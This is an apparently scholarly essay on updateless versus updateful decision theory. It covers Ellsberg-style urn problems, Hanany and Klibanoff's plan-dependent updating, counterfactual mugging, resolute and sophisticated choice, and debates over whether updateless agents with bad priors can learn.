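The plan made sense because betting on yellow as well as black hedges against a shortage of black balls, since every missing black ball means one more yellow ball. After learning "not yellow", the agent stops counting the hedge and worries about the shortage again. An agent that drops consequentialism can keep counting the hedge, even though the ball isn't yellow.

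The price of forgetting is easy to calculate. By betting on black or yellow, the agent was sure of winning with probability at least 2/3, whatever was in the urn. If it switches to red on hearing "not yellow", that guarantee drops to 1/3. An agent that foresees the switch would pay up to $33 not to hear the news. Galanis proves a general connection: an agent always welcomes more information before choosing exactly when its preferences after learning agree with its earlier ones in the right way, namely that if it prefers f to g after E, and they agree elsewhere, it preferred f all along. (The proof assumes that having already chosen an act never counts against it.)

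An updateful agent with a single prior meets Galanis's condition, yet it would do better to answer Omega before hearing how the coin landed. It would agree to pay if it answered then, but it refuses if it waits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent can choose separately for each thing it might learn. The agent can't do that in the mugging.

Designers of learning algorithms have a practical reason to care about consistency with the original plan. They often judge an algorithm by its *regret*, which is how far its results fall short of those of an agent that knew from the start which environment it was in. A bound on average regret covers a whole policy, with the average taken over the prior. If the algorithm later changes its policy by some other standard, the bound no longer applies, just as the agent with the urn loses its guarantee of 2/3.

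### Updates that depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff look for ways of updating that never lead the agent to change its plan. Their rules still apply Bayes's rule, but only to some of the candidate distributions. Which ones they update depends on the plan and the options the agent chose it from.

In outline, the agent starts by finding the candidates under which its planned act is still best, compared with the feasible acts that agree with it outside the learned event. It then keeps those, along with any others that rate the planned act at least as highly as the least favourable of them does, and conditionalizes each one. (It may keep fewer, as long as one of the candidates supporting the plan sets the worst case.)

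If the agent planned to bet on red, it keeps only the mixtures in which red is the better bet, which are those with at most 30 black balls. The probability of red after "not yellow" then runs from 1/2 to 1. If it planned to bet on black with yellow also winning, it keeps only the mixtures with at least 30 black balls, and the probability of red runs from 1/3 to 1/2. In each problem, the planned bet now has the best worst case.

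The agent can't avoid this dependence by settling on even odds for red and black whatever its plan was. Even odds would make it indifferent after "not yellow", so it could carry out either plan, but Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option. For this urn, we can use a hedge that pays $60 on red or black, and on yellow pays whatever the other bets in that problem pay. Judged beforehand, the hedge is worse than the planned bet in both problems. It is worth $20 against $33 when the bets pay nothing on yellow, and $60 against $67 when they do pay on yellow. After "not yellow", the agent must give red a probability of at least 60% to keep betting on red, and black at least 60% to keep betting on black, so no single updated belief allows both.

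Knowing the plan isn't always enough either. In one of their proofs, the agent has the same best plan on two different menus, but to stick to that plan, the agent's lowest probability for one colour must be at most 1/2 after one menu and at least 5/9 after the other. They also show that no such rule can preserve the agent's entire earlier ranking of the feasible acts that agree with its plan outside the event. Such a rule can only guarantee that the planned act stays at the top, and even then it may have to allow ties that didn't exist before.

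Hanany and Klibanoff extend the approach to less extreme attitudes towards unknown probabilities. In one example, the agent thinks it equally likely that 20 or 40 of the 60 balls are of the colour competing with the known one. It dislikes this uncertainty but doesn't consider only the worst case. After the agent learns that the ball drawn is not yellow, Bayes's rule gives the 20-ball mixture a probability of about 42%. Their rule gives it 46% if the agent planned to bet on the known colour, and 38% if it planned to bet on the competing colour with yellow also winning.

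This result is uncomfortable if these numbers are supposed to be beliefs. Two people who started with the same opinions and heard the same news now disagree about what is in the urn, only because they had planned different bets. Hanany and Klibanoff acknowledge that, psychologically, their consistency condition can be seen as a form of rationalization. They argue that an agent choosing an update rule in advance would want one that meets this condition. That argument is also based on planning, so it too depends on the agent carrying out its plan.

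An updateless version of the agent wouldn't need the adjusted beliefs. It would rank its policies once, by their lowest probability of winning across all the original mixtures, and then bet on black when it hears "not yellow" because the best policy includes that bet.

### Other ways out of the urn problem

A Bayesian can fairly reply that the urn is a problem only for people who refuse to settle on a prior. An agent with a single distribution over the mixtures can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, so it has no reason to drop either in the urn case. This reply doesn't work for the mugging, where the agent already has a single, ordinary prior for a fair coin.

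Some economists want to keep both principles without requiring a single prior. As Hanany and Klibanoff describe, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that a worst-case agent can do so if its set of candidates is *rectangular*, meaning that it contains every combination of one candidate's probability for the learned event with any candidate's probabilities given that event. The urn's set isn't rectangular. If there are no black balls, "not yellow" has probability 1/3, and red is certain given "not yellow". If there are 60 black balls, "not yellow" is certain, and red then has probability 1/3. A rectangular set would have to combine the 1/3 for "not yellow" from the first case with the 1/3 for red from the second, which makes the probability of red 1/9, even though the agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red.

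If we add all the missing combinations anyway, the lowest probability for "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 0, while "red or yellow" stays at 1/3. The agent then plans to bet on red in both problems and never has to change its mind. This makes it consistent, but it loses the preference that made Ellsberg's example interesting. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2023), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find a similar condition for agents with a less extreme dislike of unknown probabilities, which also allows both principles only in limited cases.

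An agent can also give up *reduction*, the assumption that it cares only about which outcomes its plan yields in which branches, and not about the stages that lead to them. But this doesn't allow Ellsberg's choices in the two-stage problem, since consequentialism rules them out there with or without reduction. Hill (2020) rejects the dilemma, arguing that economists have formalized dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version doesn't conflict with preferences like Ellsberg's.

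### How much consequentialism must go?

Hanany and Klibanoff's agents would still refuse to pay Omega. After learning E, they assign zero probability to every branch outside E. Their plans affect the probabilities they use inside E, but no beliefs about the Heads branch can make losing $100 better than losing nothing. Refusing also doesn't violate their consistency axiom, which doesn't cover acts that differ on Tails.

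Of Galanis's two requirements, these agents give up the one that preferences must not depend on earlier choices, but keep the one that two acts with the same outcomes inside E are equally good after E. The updateless agent also violates the latter. Even after hearing Heads, it prefers paying in the game with the $1,000 prize to paying in the game with the $50 prize, though it loses $100 and wins nothing in both.

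So the economists' examples only partly support the updateless agent. They show that someone can have reasons to let an unrealized branch affect a choice without believing in Omega. But in the urn, the unrealized branch matters because of how the agent handles unknown probabilities, and its bet after "not yellow" has no effect on what it would have won on yellow. Sticking to the plan there doesn't require the agent to accept an outcome that is certain to be worse, but paying Omega does.

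## Can an agent update its beliefs but still judge its choices from the prior?

An updateless agent can pay Omega even when it is certain how the coin landed. "Updating" can mean changing the probabilities one assigns to claims about the world, or changing one's *standpoint of evaluation*, the probabilities one uses to rank one's options. An updateful agent changes both together, whereas an updateless agent can become certain of Heads and still rank its options by a prior that gives Heads a probability of one half.

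### A side bet on Heads

Suppose a bookmaker is standing next to Omega. Once the agent has heard that the coin landed Heads, the bookmaker offers it a bet that wins $1 on Heads and loses $99 on Tails. The bookmaker approaches only agents who have heard Heads, and Omega ignores the bet when it makes its prediction. The agent now has four policies:

| Policy on hearing Heads | Heads branch | Tails branch | Value under the prior |
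|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet and pay Omega | −$99 | +$1,000 | +$450.50 |
| Decline the bet and pay Omega | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450.00 |
| Accept the bet and refuse Omega | +$1 | $0 | +$0.50 |
| Decline the bet and refuse Omega | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best policy accepts the bet and pays Omega. The possible $99 loss doesn't appear in the table because the bookmaker makes no offer on Tails.

We can't infer the agent's confidence in Heads from these two acts, because no single credence fits both. Someone with credence c in Heads accepts the bet if c × $1 is more than (1 − c) × $99, so c must be above 0.99. If the same person saw Omega's request as a gamble that loses $100 on Heads and wins $1,000 on Tails, they would pay only if c were below 10/11, or about 0.91.

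The agent's response to the bet follows its evidence. If the bookmaker offered the bet before the toss, it would be worth ½ × $1 − ½ × $99 = −$49, and the agent would decline. Suppose instead that the bookmaker comes after the agent has glimpsed the coin but before Omega has spoken, and offers the bet whenever the coin looked like Heads. If glimpses are wrong 2% of the time, accepting is worth ½ × (0.98 × $1 − 0.02 × $99) = −$0.50, so the agent declines. If they are wrong 0.5% of the time, accepting is worth +$0.25, so it accepts. A conditionalizer would make the same choices.

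### What does the agent believe?

The natural answer is that the agent believes the coin landed Heads but evaluates its options from the prior. If someone paid it for accurate forecasts, it would report a 100% probability of Heads, for the same reason that Dai's AI reported 4/9 for the second red ball. Paying Omega doesn't mean the agent doubts how the coin landed, just as paying up on a lost football bet doesn't mean the bettor doubts who won.

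Some philosophers and economists, however, hold that a person's credences are just the probabilities that make sense of their choices. On that view the agent has no credence in Heads, since no single probability fits all its choices. Even its response to the side bet could change while its evidence stays the same. Suppose that on Tails another bookmaker pays $10 to agents that would have declined the bet on Heads. On average, accepting then gains $0.50 but gives up $5, so the best policy is to decline.

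People's bets are poor evidence of their beliefs when something else they care about depends on how they bet. If a friend offers me $10 to turn down a good bet, my refusal isn't evidence of what I believe. An updateless agent differs only in that the $10 can be in a branch it knows isn't actual.

We can't always find a single belief behind the agent's choices by supposing that it thinks it may be a simulation in Omega's predictor. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* includes problems in which no reasonable beliefs of this kind lead a causal agent to the best policy.

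"It believes Heads" seems the better description of an agent that makes forecasts and takes bets, because this description correctly predicts what the agent does wherever the branches don't interact. But Dai's algorithm only has to turn an input string into an output, and it could do this without storing a credence in Heads.

The separation weakens one argument for maximizing expected utility, that it makes an agent's successive choices consistent with each other. An updateless agent really makes only one choice, of a policy, so it has no later choices to keep consistent with it. It would have to justify maximizing expected utility with axioms about how to rank policies at a single time.

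### Evaluating a response without assuming the observation

An agent that compares whole policies never has to evaluate a response on its own. To evaluate only "pay on hearing Heads", an updateful evidential agent conditions on having heard Heads and on paying. An updateless agent has to suppose that it pays if it hears Heads, without supposing that it does hear Heads.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents decision problems as causal diagrams in which the agent's decision rule has its own node. It concludes that to act as you would have precommitted to act, you must choose a rule instead of an act and also stop conditioning on what you observe. An agent that ranks rules after conditioning on Heads still refuses to pay. The paper therefore prefers the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

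Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who works on the mathematics of agents, has studied what the supposition "I do a if I observe o" should do to an agent's probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks that dark and clear skies are equally likely, and that it is equally likely to carry or leave its umbrella under either. Each combination has a probability of one quarter. The agent now supposes that it carries the umbrella if the sky is dark. There are two natural ways to adjust its probabilities:

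| | Dark, carry | Dark, leave | Clear, carry | Clear, leave | Probability of a dark sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the supposition | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Condition on the implication | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Condition on the conditional | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Conditioning on the implication "dark sky, therefore umbrella" rules out "dark, leave", the one combination that contradicts it, and rescales the others. This makes a dark sky less likely, though the agent's umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Conditioning on the conditional instead moves the probability of "dark, leave" to "dark, carry" and leaves the clear-sky combinations unchanged. Garrabrant interprets the supposition in the second way.

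The implication can lead to bad choices. Suppose the agent loses 10 units of utility to gloom under a dark sky, plus 2 if it carries its umbrella or 3.75 if it doesn't, and loses nothing under a clear sky. The agent is 90% sure that it would carry the umbrella under a dark sky. Supposing the implication "if dark, I leave it" lowers the probability of a dark sky from 50% to about 9%, for an expected loss of 1.25. Supposing "if dark, I carry it" lowers the probability to about 47%, for an expected loss of about 5.7. The agent would therefore plan to leave the umbrella, because it rarely does so under a dark sky and supposing that it would makes a dark sky seem unlikely. With the conditional, the probability of a dark sky stays at 50%, the expected losses are 6 for carrying and 6.875 for leaving, and the agent plans to carry the umbrella.

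Mathematically, both methods look for the distribution closest to the prior that satisfies the supposition. The distance from P to Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w)/Q(w)),

which is usually different from the distance from Q to P. Let P be the prior and Q the new distribution. Minimizing D(Q‖P) gives the implication. Minimizing D(P‖Q) gives the conditional, if we require the agent to carry the umbrella under a dark sky with some probability x and then let x approach 1. The limit is necessary because D(P‖Q) is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P considers possible.

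The conditional has a drawback, which Garrabrant points out. It never lets an agent's response change the probability of the observation, so it gives the wrong answer in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. It also leaves everything outside the observed branch as it was. In the mugging, supposing "I pay if I hear Heads" changes the outcome on Heads but not the chance of a prize on Tails. The supposition's value is then

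P(o) · E(u | o, a) + a constant,

which ranks acts just as updating does. Garrabrant suggests applying the supposition to every instance of the agent at once, including the one in the predictor's head. This would link the branches, but the agent would have to know in advance where all its instances are. The formula P(w | π) avoids this by making the policy itself something on which a branch can depend, though the prior must then say how each branch depends on it.

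Philosophers face the same choice between conditionals when they ask what a plan is. In *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, Huttegger and Rothfus (2021) consider an agent that ranks claims by how good it would be to learn that they are true. They call the agent dynamically consistent if, whenever a plan is acceptable at the start, the rest of the plan is still acceptable at any later point the plan allows the agent to reach. If plans are made of implications, an agent that ranks claims this way can be dynamically inconsistent, because learning that an implication is true may also be good or bad news about which situation will arise.

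They prove that the inconsistency disappears if plans are made of conditionals with two properties. First, "if Heads, pay" is at least as good as "if Heads, refuse" exactly when "Heads and I pay" is at least as good as "Heads and I refuse". Second, the value of a plan is the sum of the values of its parts, provided that exactly one of their conditions will come true. This is a reasonable way to plan for the weather, but an agent that evaluated plans this way would plan from the outset to refuse Omega, because "Heads and I refuse" is better than "Heads and I pay". It would be consistent only because it had left the prize out of the plan's value.

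### The next act or the whole policy

When an agent acts many times, it also has to decide how much of its own future behaviour to treat as evidence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) defines two evidential agents. Both condition on their history, but one also conditions on its next act and the other on everything it would do from then on.

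They illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people sick and fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so neither agent would pet one. Before it knows whether it will meet a kitten, each agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The agent that looks only at its next act goes to the doctor. The agent that looks at its whole policy reasons that it wouldn't pet a kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and stays home.

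The formula behind this conclusion rules out every history that contradicts the policy, so it conditions on an implication. For example, suppose half of all agents have the parasite, half meet a kitten, and 80% of infected agents but only 20% of healthy ones would pet it. Even before any kitten has appeared, ruling out "meets a kitten and pets it" lowers the probability of the parasite from 50% to 40%.

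Everitt and colleagues ask whether such an agent could plan to do something very unlikely if it rained, in order to make rain less likely. They answer that most such plans would fail their consistency requirement, because once it was raining, the unlikely act would usually not be the best one. Their agent avoids the umbrella mistake by ranking its acts again after each observation.

This also means that an agent can take its whole policy into account without being updateless. In one of Everitt and colleagues' variants of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents avoid looking because they know they would take both boxes after seeing inside. For causal agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next act alone, since a causal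 agent doesn't treat its own choices as evidence.

### Is updating a kind of indifference?

It remains to ask which probabilities *should* rank an agent's options. Benya Fallenstein, a co-author of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, has examined the idea that updating is really a matter of what one cares about. On this reading, an updateful agent doesn't rank its options by new probabilities. It keeps its prior and is indifferent to branches in which the version of itself making the decision doesn't exist. It chooses the policy that maximizes

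Σ P(w | π) · m(w, π) · u(w, π),

where m is 1 if someone with the agent's present observation exists in the branch and 0 otherwise. If the probability of the observation is the same under every policy, this ranks policies just as updating does.

This makes refusing Omega look strangely selfish. On Tails the agent still exists, but the version of it that heard Heads doesn't. An agent that refuses on these grounds must care nothing for someone who was exactly like it until a moment ago. If it instead gives the Tails branch a weight of k relative to the Heads branch, it pays whenever k × $1,000 is more than $100, so a weight of 0.11 is enough.

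Fallenstein objects to this reading with a case where it gives a bad answer. You wake in the distant future, and Omega hands you a button that does nothing except make you slightly ill. Omega gives you this button only if either humanity flourished and it predicted that you would press the button, or humanity died out and it predicted that you wouldn't. Suppose that these two fates are equally likely under your prior, that flourishing is worth 1,000 and illness is worth −1, and that Omega is always right.

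| Policy | Value under the prior | Value with indifference | Value after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 499.5 | 499.5 | 999 |
| Don't press | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Pressing has no effect on humanity's fate, so the best policy is not to press. The indifferent agent presses because it ignores the flourishing world in which it never receives a button. An agent that updates also presses if it reasons evidentially, but not if it reasons causally. So, like XOR blackmail, the case counts against the combination of updating and evidential reasoning.

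Fallenstein also points out that indifference, unlike ordinary expected utility, requires a zero point for utility. Suppose policy A leads to your present observation with probability 0.9 and an outcome worth 1, while policy B leads to it with probability 0.1 and an outcome worth 2. The indifferent agent scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.2, so it prefers A. Subtracting 3 from every utility shouldn't affect the choice, but A then scores −1.8 and B scores −0.1, so the agent prefers B.

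The best defence of the indifference reading is that some agents may really care in this way. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* suggests that updating may be right for people with *indexical* values, which concern what happens to "me, here and now" rather than to the world as a whole. Fallenstein accepts that someone could have such values but doubts that many people do. An agent with such values can still be updateless, because the indifference is then part of its utility function and it can still rank its policies by its prior.

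### Does only the present matter?

Another way to defend updating is to deny that an agent has any obligation to its earlier point of view. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that what you ought to believe at one time doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other times, and that your past and future attitudes should have no more authority over you than other people's.

One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body, and builds exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the traveller. But if the Los Angeles copy receives new evidence, we can say what she should believe without settling that dispute. Applying conditionalization would mean settling it, because conditionalization requires people to start from their *own* earlier credences. Hedden would replace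 conditionalization with a rule about which credences a person's present evidence supports.

DiGiovanni uses this view to argue against updateless choice. Suppose you plan to leave the $1,000 behind if you see a million dollars in the transparent box, and then you see it. On this view, the person who planned and the person now looking at the money are two decision-makers with different evidence. The earlier one can bind the later one, for instance with a contract, but not just by intending something. An updateless agent may reply that it is choosing a policy, and that leaving the $1,000 is the best one. DiGiovanni answers that this policy is best only from the perspective of someone who doesn't know what is in the boxes, so the reply assumes that updateless choice is correct.

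But an updateless agent can make the same complaint about DiGiovanni's argument. DiGiovanni says that an agent should succeed by its own present lights, and takes those to be its present beliefs. The agent facing Omega now believes that the coin landed Heads, but it also now ranks its options by the prior. Hedden's principles about belief don't forbid this. Nor does the prior have to come from an earlier self. If it consists of the probabilities one ought to have with no evidence, as Meacham prefers, then the copy in Los Angeles can use it without knowing whether she is the traveller. Time-slice rationality therefore undermines loyalty to one's past self as a reason for paying, but to show that paying is irrational, DiGiovanni needs the further premise that an agent should rank its options by probabilities that reflect its present evidence.

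Critics of time-slice rationality also object that it neglects how many activities take time. The review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of earning a degree, which requires choosing a subject and staying with it for years. Hedden replies that people who respond sensibly to their evidence at each moment will usually be consistent over time as a by-product.

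*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody, 2019) suggests that inconsistency looks foolish because people want to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves. In one example, you prefer a beach holiday to a skiing holiday, so you put a $50 voucher in the box with the beach holiday. You then change your mind and take the other box, losing the voucher. This seems irrational, and you could have hidden your change of heart by taking the beach holiday. In a second example, you know only that your favourite holiday is probably in a certain box. You put the voucher there, learn that the holiday is in the other box, and take that one. You lose $50 again, but nobody thinks you foolish, because no choice of box could have hidden your bad luck.

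If Doody is right, our sense that people should stick to their plans may be a poor guide to rationality. That would weaken the intuitive case for follow-through, the premise that one should do what one ought to have planned.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers were arguing about whether to keep to unwelcome plans long before anyone proposed updateless decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon, you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. Knowing this, you will find it hard to form the intention tonight.

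A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will want to do later and plans around it. It expects not to drink, so it can't intend to, and it doesn't get the million. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan and carries it out. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that drinking is rational for someone who did well to adopt the plan. In their view, an agent acts rationally when it follows the way of deliberating that serves it best, even if another act would serve it better at the time.

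Sophisticated choice can be expensive. In another of Everitt and colleagues' variants of Newcomb's problem, an agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor hasn't made its prediction yet, because it knows it would otherwise take both. If the predictor is right, the agent ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. An agent that could resolve to take one box without a contract would save the $300,000.

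A sophisticated chooser, by contrast, never adopts a plan that it will later abandon. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) compares its plan to an equilibrium in a game between the agent's present and future selves, where no self gains by departing from its part. The plan is credible because no self has to act against its preferences. Resolute choice does require this, and the paper calls the psychological feasibility of resolute choice a fundamental problem. Like an updateless agent, a resolute agent also gives up the economists' axiom of consequentialism, because its choice can depend on parts of the problem that it can no longer reach.

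McClennen describes resoluteness as a "cooperative arrangement" between the agent's present and future selves. This description fits the toxin puzzle, where the self who falls ill also has the million dollars, and Parfit's hitchhiker, where the traveller who pays in the city is alive. It fits the mugging less well, since an agent that hears Heads and pays has gained nothing from the arrangement. In Nesov's version, the agent also has no chance to adopt a plan before the toss. Updateless choice therefore requires more than resoluteness, because the agent must carry out a plan it never made for the benefit of a self that never existed.

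Resoluteness also matters outside thought experiments about Omega. Lara Buchak defends a theory that allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes when they take risks. Someone who does this may prefer one plan beforehand and another partway through. Buchak has argued that either sophisticated or resolute choice can make such a person's behaviour over time rational. Briggs replies that sophisticated choice can't. If Briggs is right, Buchak's theory depends on resoluteness.

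### A theory of commitment

Perhaps the two sides keep disagreeing because they are answering different questions. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes that decision theory should study which choices are rational, and a separate theory should study what an agent should commit itself to. An agent would make one general commitment, as early as it could, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It would then act like an updateless agent without having to claim that each act is rational.

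Schmied tests the idea on a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. You are the last person alive and must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in the left box if it expected you to take the right one on seeing a bomb, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases, and you can see a bomb. The policy of taking the left box anyway almost always avoids both the bomb and the cleaning. Unless dying is more than a trillion trillion times worse than cleaning, this is the best policy, so an updateless agent takes the left box and dies.

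Many people find this absurd as advice about what to choose, but it is easier to accept as a very unlikely bad outcome of a commitment that was worth making. Treating it as a commitment also explains the side bet, since someone who is certain of Heads can take the bookmaker's dollar and still owe Omega $100.

DiGiovanni's strongest objection is that people may mistake intentions for commitments. If you could still take the other box when the time comes, a good predictor will have taken that into account, and you will have given something up without the benefit of being bound. Schmied answers that the mind can bind itself to some extent. For example, telling yourself at night to get up early can get you out of bed. DiGiovanni accepts that this works for early mornings and trips to the gym, where habit and conscience help, but doubts that it extends to leaving behind money you can see.

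The result also depends on when the agent commits. Suppose it first considers committing after Omega tells it that the coin landed Heads. If it chooses a commitment using its current beliefs, it will commit to paying in every future game whose coin it hasn't seen, but not in this one, where paying can only lose it $100. To include this game, it would have to choose the commitment using its prior instead.

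## Does a fully updateless agent benefit from finding out what world it is in?

An agent that ranks its policies by its prior needs a good prior. This need is easy to miss in the counterfactual mugging because the story stipulates that the coin is fair, so the agent starts with the right probabilities. Real agents may start with badly wrong beliefs, and they rely on experience to correct them. Critics object that experience can't correct an updateless agent.

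Cole Wyeth, a researcher in algorithmic information theory, argues in the 2025 post *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that a prior is just a set of mistaken beliefs unless it captures something about reality. Ordinary agents with reasonable priors should come to agree as they gather evidence, but an updateless agent has to honour every commitment it would have made at some earlier time. Supporters of updatelessness disagree about how early that time is. On the strictest view, it is before the agent exists, because someone deciding whether to build the agent may have reasoned about its code. The agent would then be bound by commitments that suit an agent with no knowledge of the universe, and it might follow a bad strategy forever.

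Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless agents with Abram Demski (a co-author of *Understanding Trust*), made a similar argument in 2024. A fully updateless agent may do well in situations that its prior judged correctly, but it may also act very foolishly because of false beliefs it held when it froze its prior. Soto doubts that there is a safe time to freeze it, since there is always more to learn and the agent can't tell beforehand what will matter.

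The complaint combines three claims: that the agent ignores what it discovers, that its prior never stops mattering, and that its prior may leave out the true world.

### Does the agent ignore its discoveries?

Suppose an agent is in one of two worlds, A or B. Its prior gives A a probability of 1/1,000 and B 999/1,000. Red berries are food in A, where eating them is worth $10 to the agent, and poison in B, where eating them costs it $10. Before it gets hungry, the agent will see proof of which world it is in.

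Without the proof, its best policy would be to leave the berries alone, since eating them is worth about −$9.98 under the prior. With the proof, its best policy is to eat them in A and leave them in B. That policy is worth only one cent under the prior, because A is very improbable, but an agent that is in A gets the full $10. A conditionalizer would do the same, so the two agree here, as the two doctors did.

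An updateless agent never expects to lose by receiving information, as long as nobody else reacts to its having the information. It can still follow any policy it could have followed without the observation, by choosing the same act whatever it observes.

Soto described updateless agents as "scared" to learn. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognize updatelessness in that description. In his view, a rational agent never needs to stay ignorant unless someone goes out of their way to punish it for knowing something. For an updateless agent, learning means responding to news as its past self would have wanted, so learning can't bring it into conflict with its past self or its counterparts in other branches.

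Soto agreed, and admitted that "scared" may have been an unfair caricature. Soto said the problem is which actions the prior allows to depend on which information. An agent that lets its action depend on what another agent does can respond well to that agent, but the other agent may exploit this. No rule for when to allow the dependence works for every prior. Agents with different priors will allow it in different cases, and they have to choose before they have the information that would show whether the choice was a mistake.

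Yudkowsky's reply shows that information can't hurt an updateless agent *by the standards of its own prior*. Soto concedes this, and says that anyone who simply wants to maximize expected value under a prior should be updateless. But the reply doesn't show that an agent with a bad prior will use information well. Soto's answer shows that how well an agent uses information depends on its prior, but not that real agents' priors would often be bad enough to matter. Soto thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, which is a conjecture about the priors they would have.

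### Does the prior ever stop mattering?

To see how a prior can keep its influence, add a predictor to world B. The predictor pays the agent $1 if the agent *would* give up c dollars on seeing proof that it is in A. Giving up the money in A does no good there. The two policies are worth

Give up c in A: −c/1,000 + 999/1,000

Keep the money in A: 0.

Giving it up is better whenever c is less than $999. An updateless agent that has seen decisive proof of A will therefore hand over $998 so that it would have received $1 in a world it knows isn't actual. The same agent makes full use of the proof when it decides to eat the berries, but no use of it when it decides to hand over the money.

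More evidence for A doesn't help, because the agent already has proof and the trade-off depends on the prior probability of A, which stays at 1/1,000. More detailed evidence can even make things worse, because a more specific situation has a lower prior probability and so gets less weight. Suppose that in A the agent watches ten tosses of a fair coin before it decides, and that the predictor in B asks what the agent would do after seeing exactly that sequence. That history has a prior probability of 1 in 1,024,000, so the best policy gives up any amount below $1,022,976.

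An ordinary Bayesian's prior, by contrast, usually "washes out". A conditionalizer with the same prior starts with odds of 1 to 999 for A. If each observation is ten times as likely in A as in B, it multiplies the odds by ten. After three observations the odds are about even, and after six the agent is 99.9% sure of A. A prior of one in a million would delay this by only three observations. Once the conditionalizer is sure of A, it won't pay even a cent for the predictor's dollar.

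This happens only if the prior gives the true world some probability, the observations keep favouring that world over its rivals, and the agent acts in a way that lets it make those observations. Suppose an agent earns $1 a day in its present job. It thinks there is a 50% chance that any other job would pay $1.50 a day forever, and a 50% chance that leaving would earn it nothing forever. Leaving is worth 75 cents a day on average, so the agent stays. While it stays, it earns $1 a day under either hypothesis, so its credence remains at 50% however long it works there.

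*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves a version of this for AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which conditionalizes and gives some prior probability to every computable environment. The proof constructs a "dogmatic" prior that assigns high probability to an environment where any departure from some chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI follows the policy, this environment looks exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments, so its probability never changes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that such a prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy whose rewards stay above some positive level. Even with a less extreme prior, AIXI doesn't explore enough to be sure of eventually acting optimally, so the bias in its prior can last indefinitely.

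Wyeth's complaint about bad strategies that last forever therefore applies to some updateful agents too, as Wyeth acknowledges. But the agent in the job example is stuck because it lacks evidence. If its employer closes down, it has to try another job, and the first day's pay there settles the question. The updateless agent in A already has conclusive evidence, so no experiment could change what it does.

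Demski and a commenter discuss the same difference in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. The commenter asks whether the problem is special to updateless agents, since an updateful agent might also avoid apples all its life if it is confident that a god will reward it after death. Demski answers that updateful agents have better remedies, because evidence can count against the god and a designer can give the agent direct feedback about the value of apples. Neither remedy reduces the weight an updateless agent gives to a branch it has already ruled out.

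### Muggings without end

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives several examples meant to make this persistence look bad. In one, Omega comes back every week with the *same* coin toss. With the prize used here, an agent that pays for a hundred weeks loses $10,000 on Heads and would have gained $100,000 on Tails, so the policy is worth $45,000 under the prior. To the agent, the hundredth payment looks as good as the first. Demski expects that many readers would feel foolish by then for having given up so much for the sake of a world that isn't real.

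Several commenters weren't persuaded. One pointed out that the case is like a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, so someone who accepts the first bargain has no new reason to refuse the second. That seems right. The repetition makes the cost more vivid but doesn't add a new argument. Demski agreed that the example mainly appeals to people who already share the intuition.

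Demski's essay also imagines a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward agents for having an updateful policy. Suppose the agent's prior gives this world a probability of one half, and that a policy of paying Omega would gain the agent $450 on average on Earth. If the lizards' reward is more than $450, the agent should refuse to pay Omega, and it will refuse even after learning that it lives on Earth. If the prior probability of Lizard World were one in a million, the reward would have to be about $450 million to justify refusing.

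To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent needs a broad prior that gives weight to many strange possibilities. But the broader the prior, the more worlds it includes where the agent would be rewarded for acting badly in this one. Demski concludes that an updateless agent with a broad prior will therefore probably fail to learn.

One reader objected that for every Lizard World there may be an anti-Lizard World that punishes the same behaviour. Only the difference between them affects the choice, just as the choice in the mugging depends on how common Omega is relative to No-mega. The rewards and punishments might largely cancel out, and a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be would also make very improbable worlds matter less. But nobody has shown that the rewards and punishments cancel for a realistic prior, so how often an updateless agent would go wrong remains an open question.

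### When finding out is worth nothing

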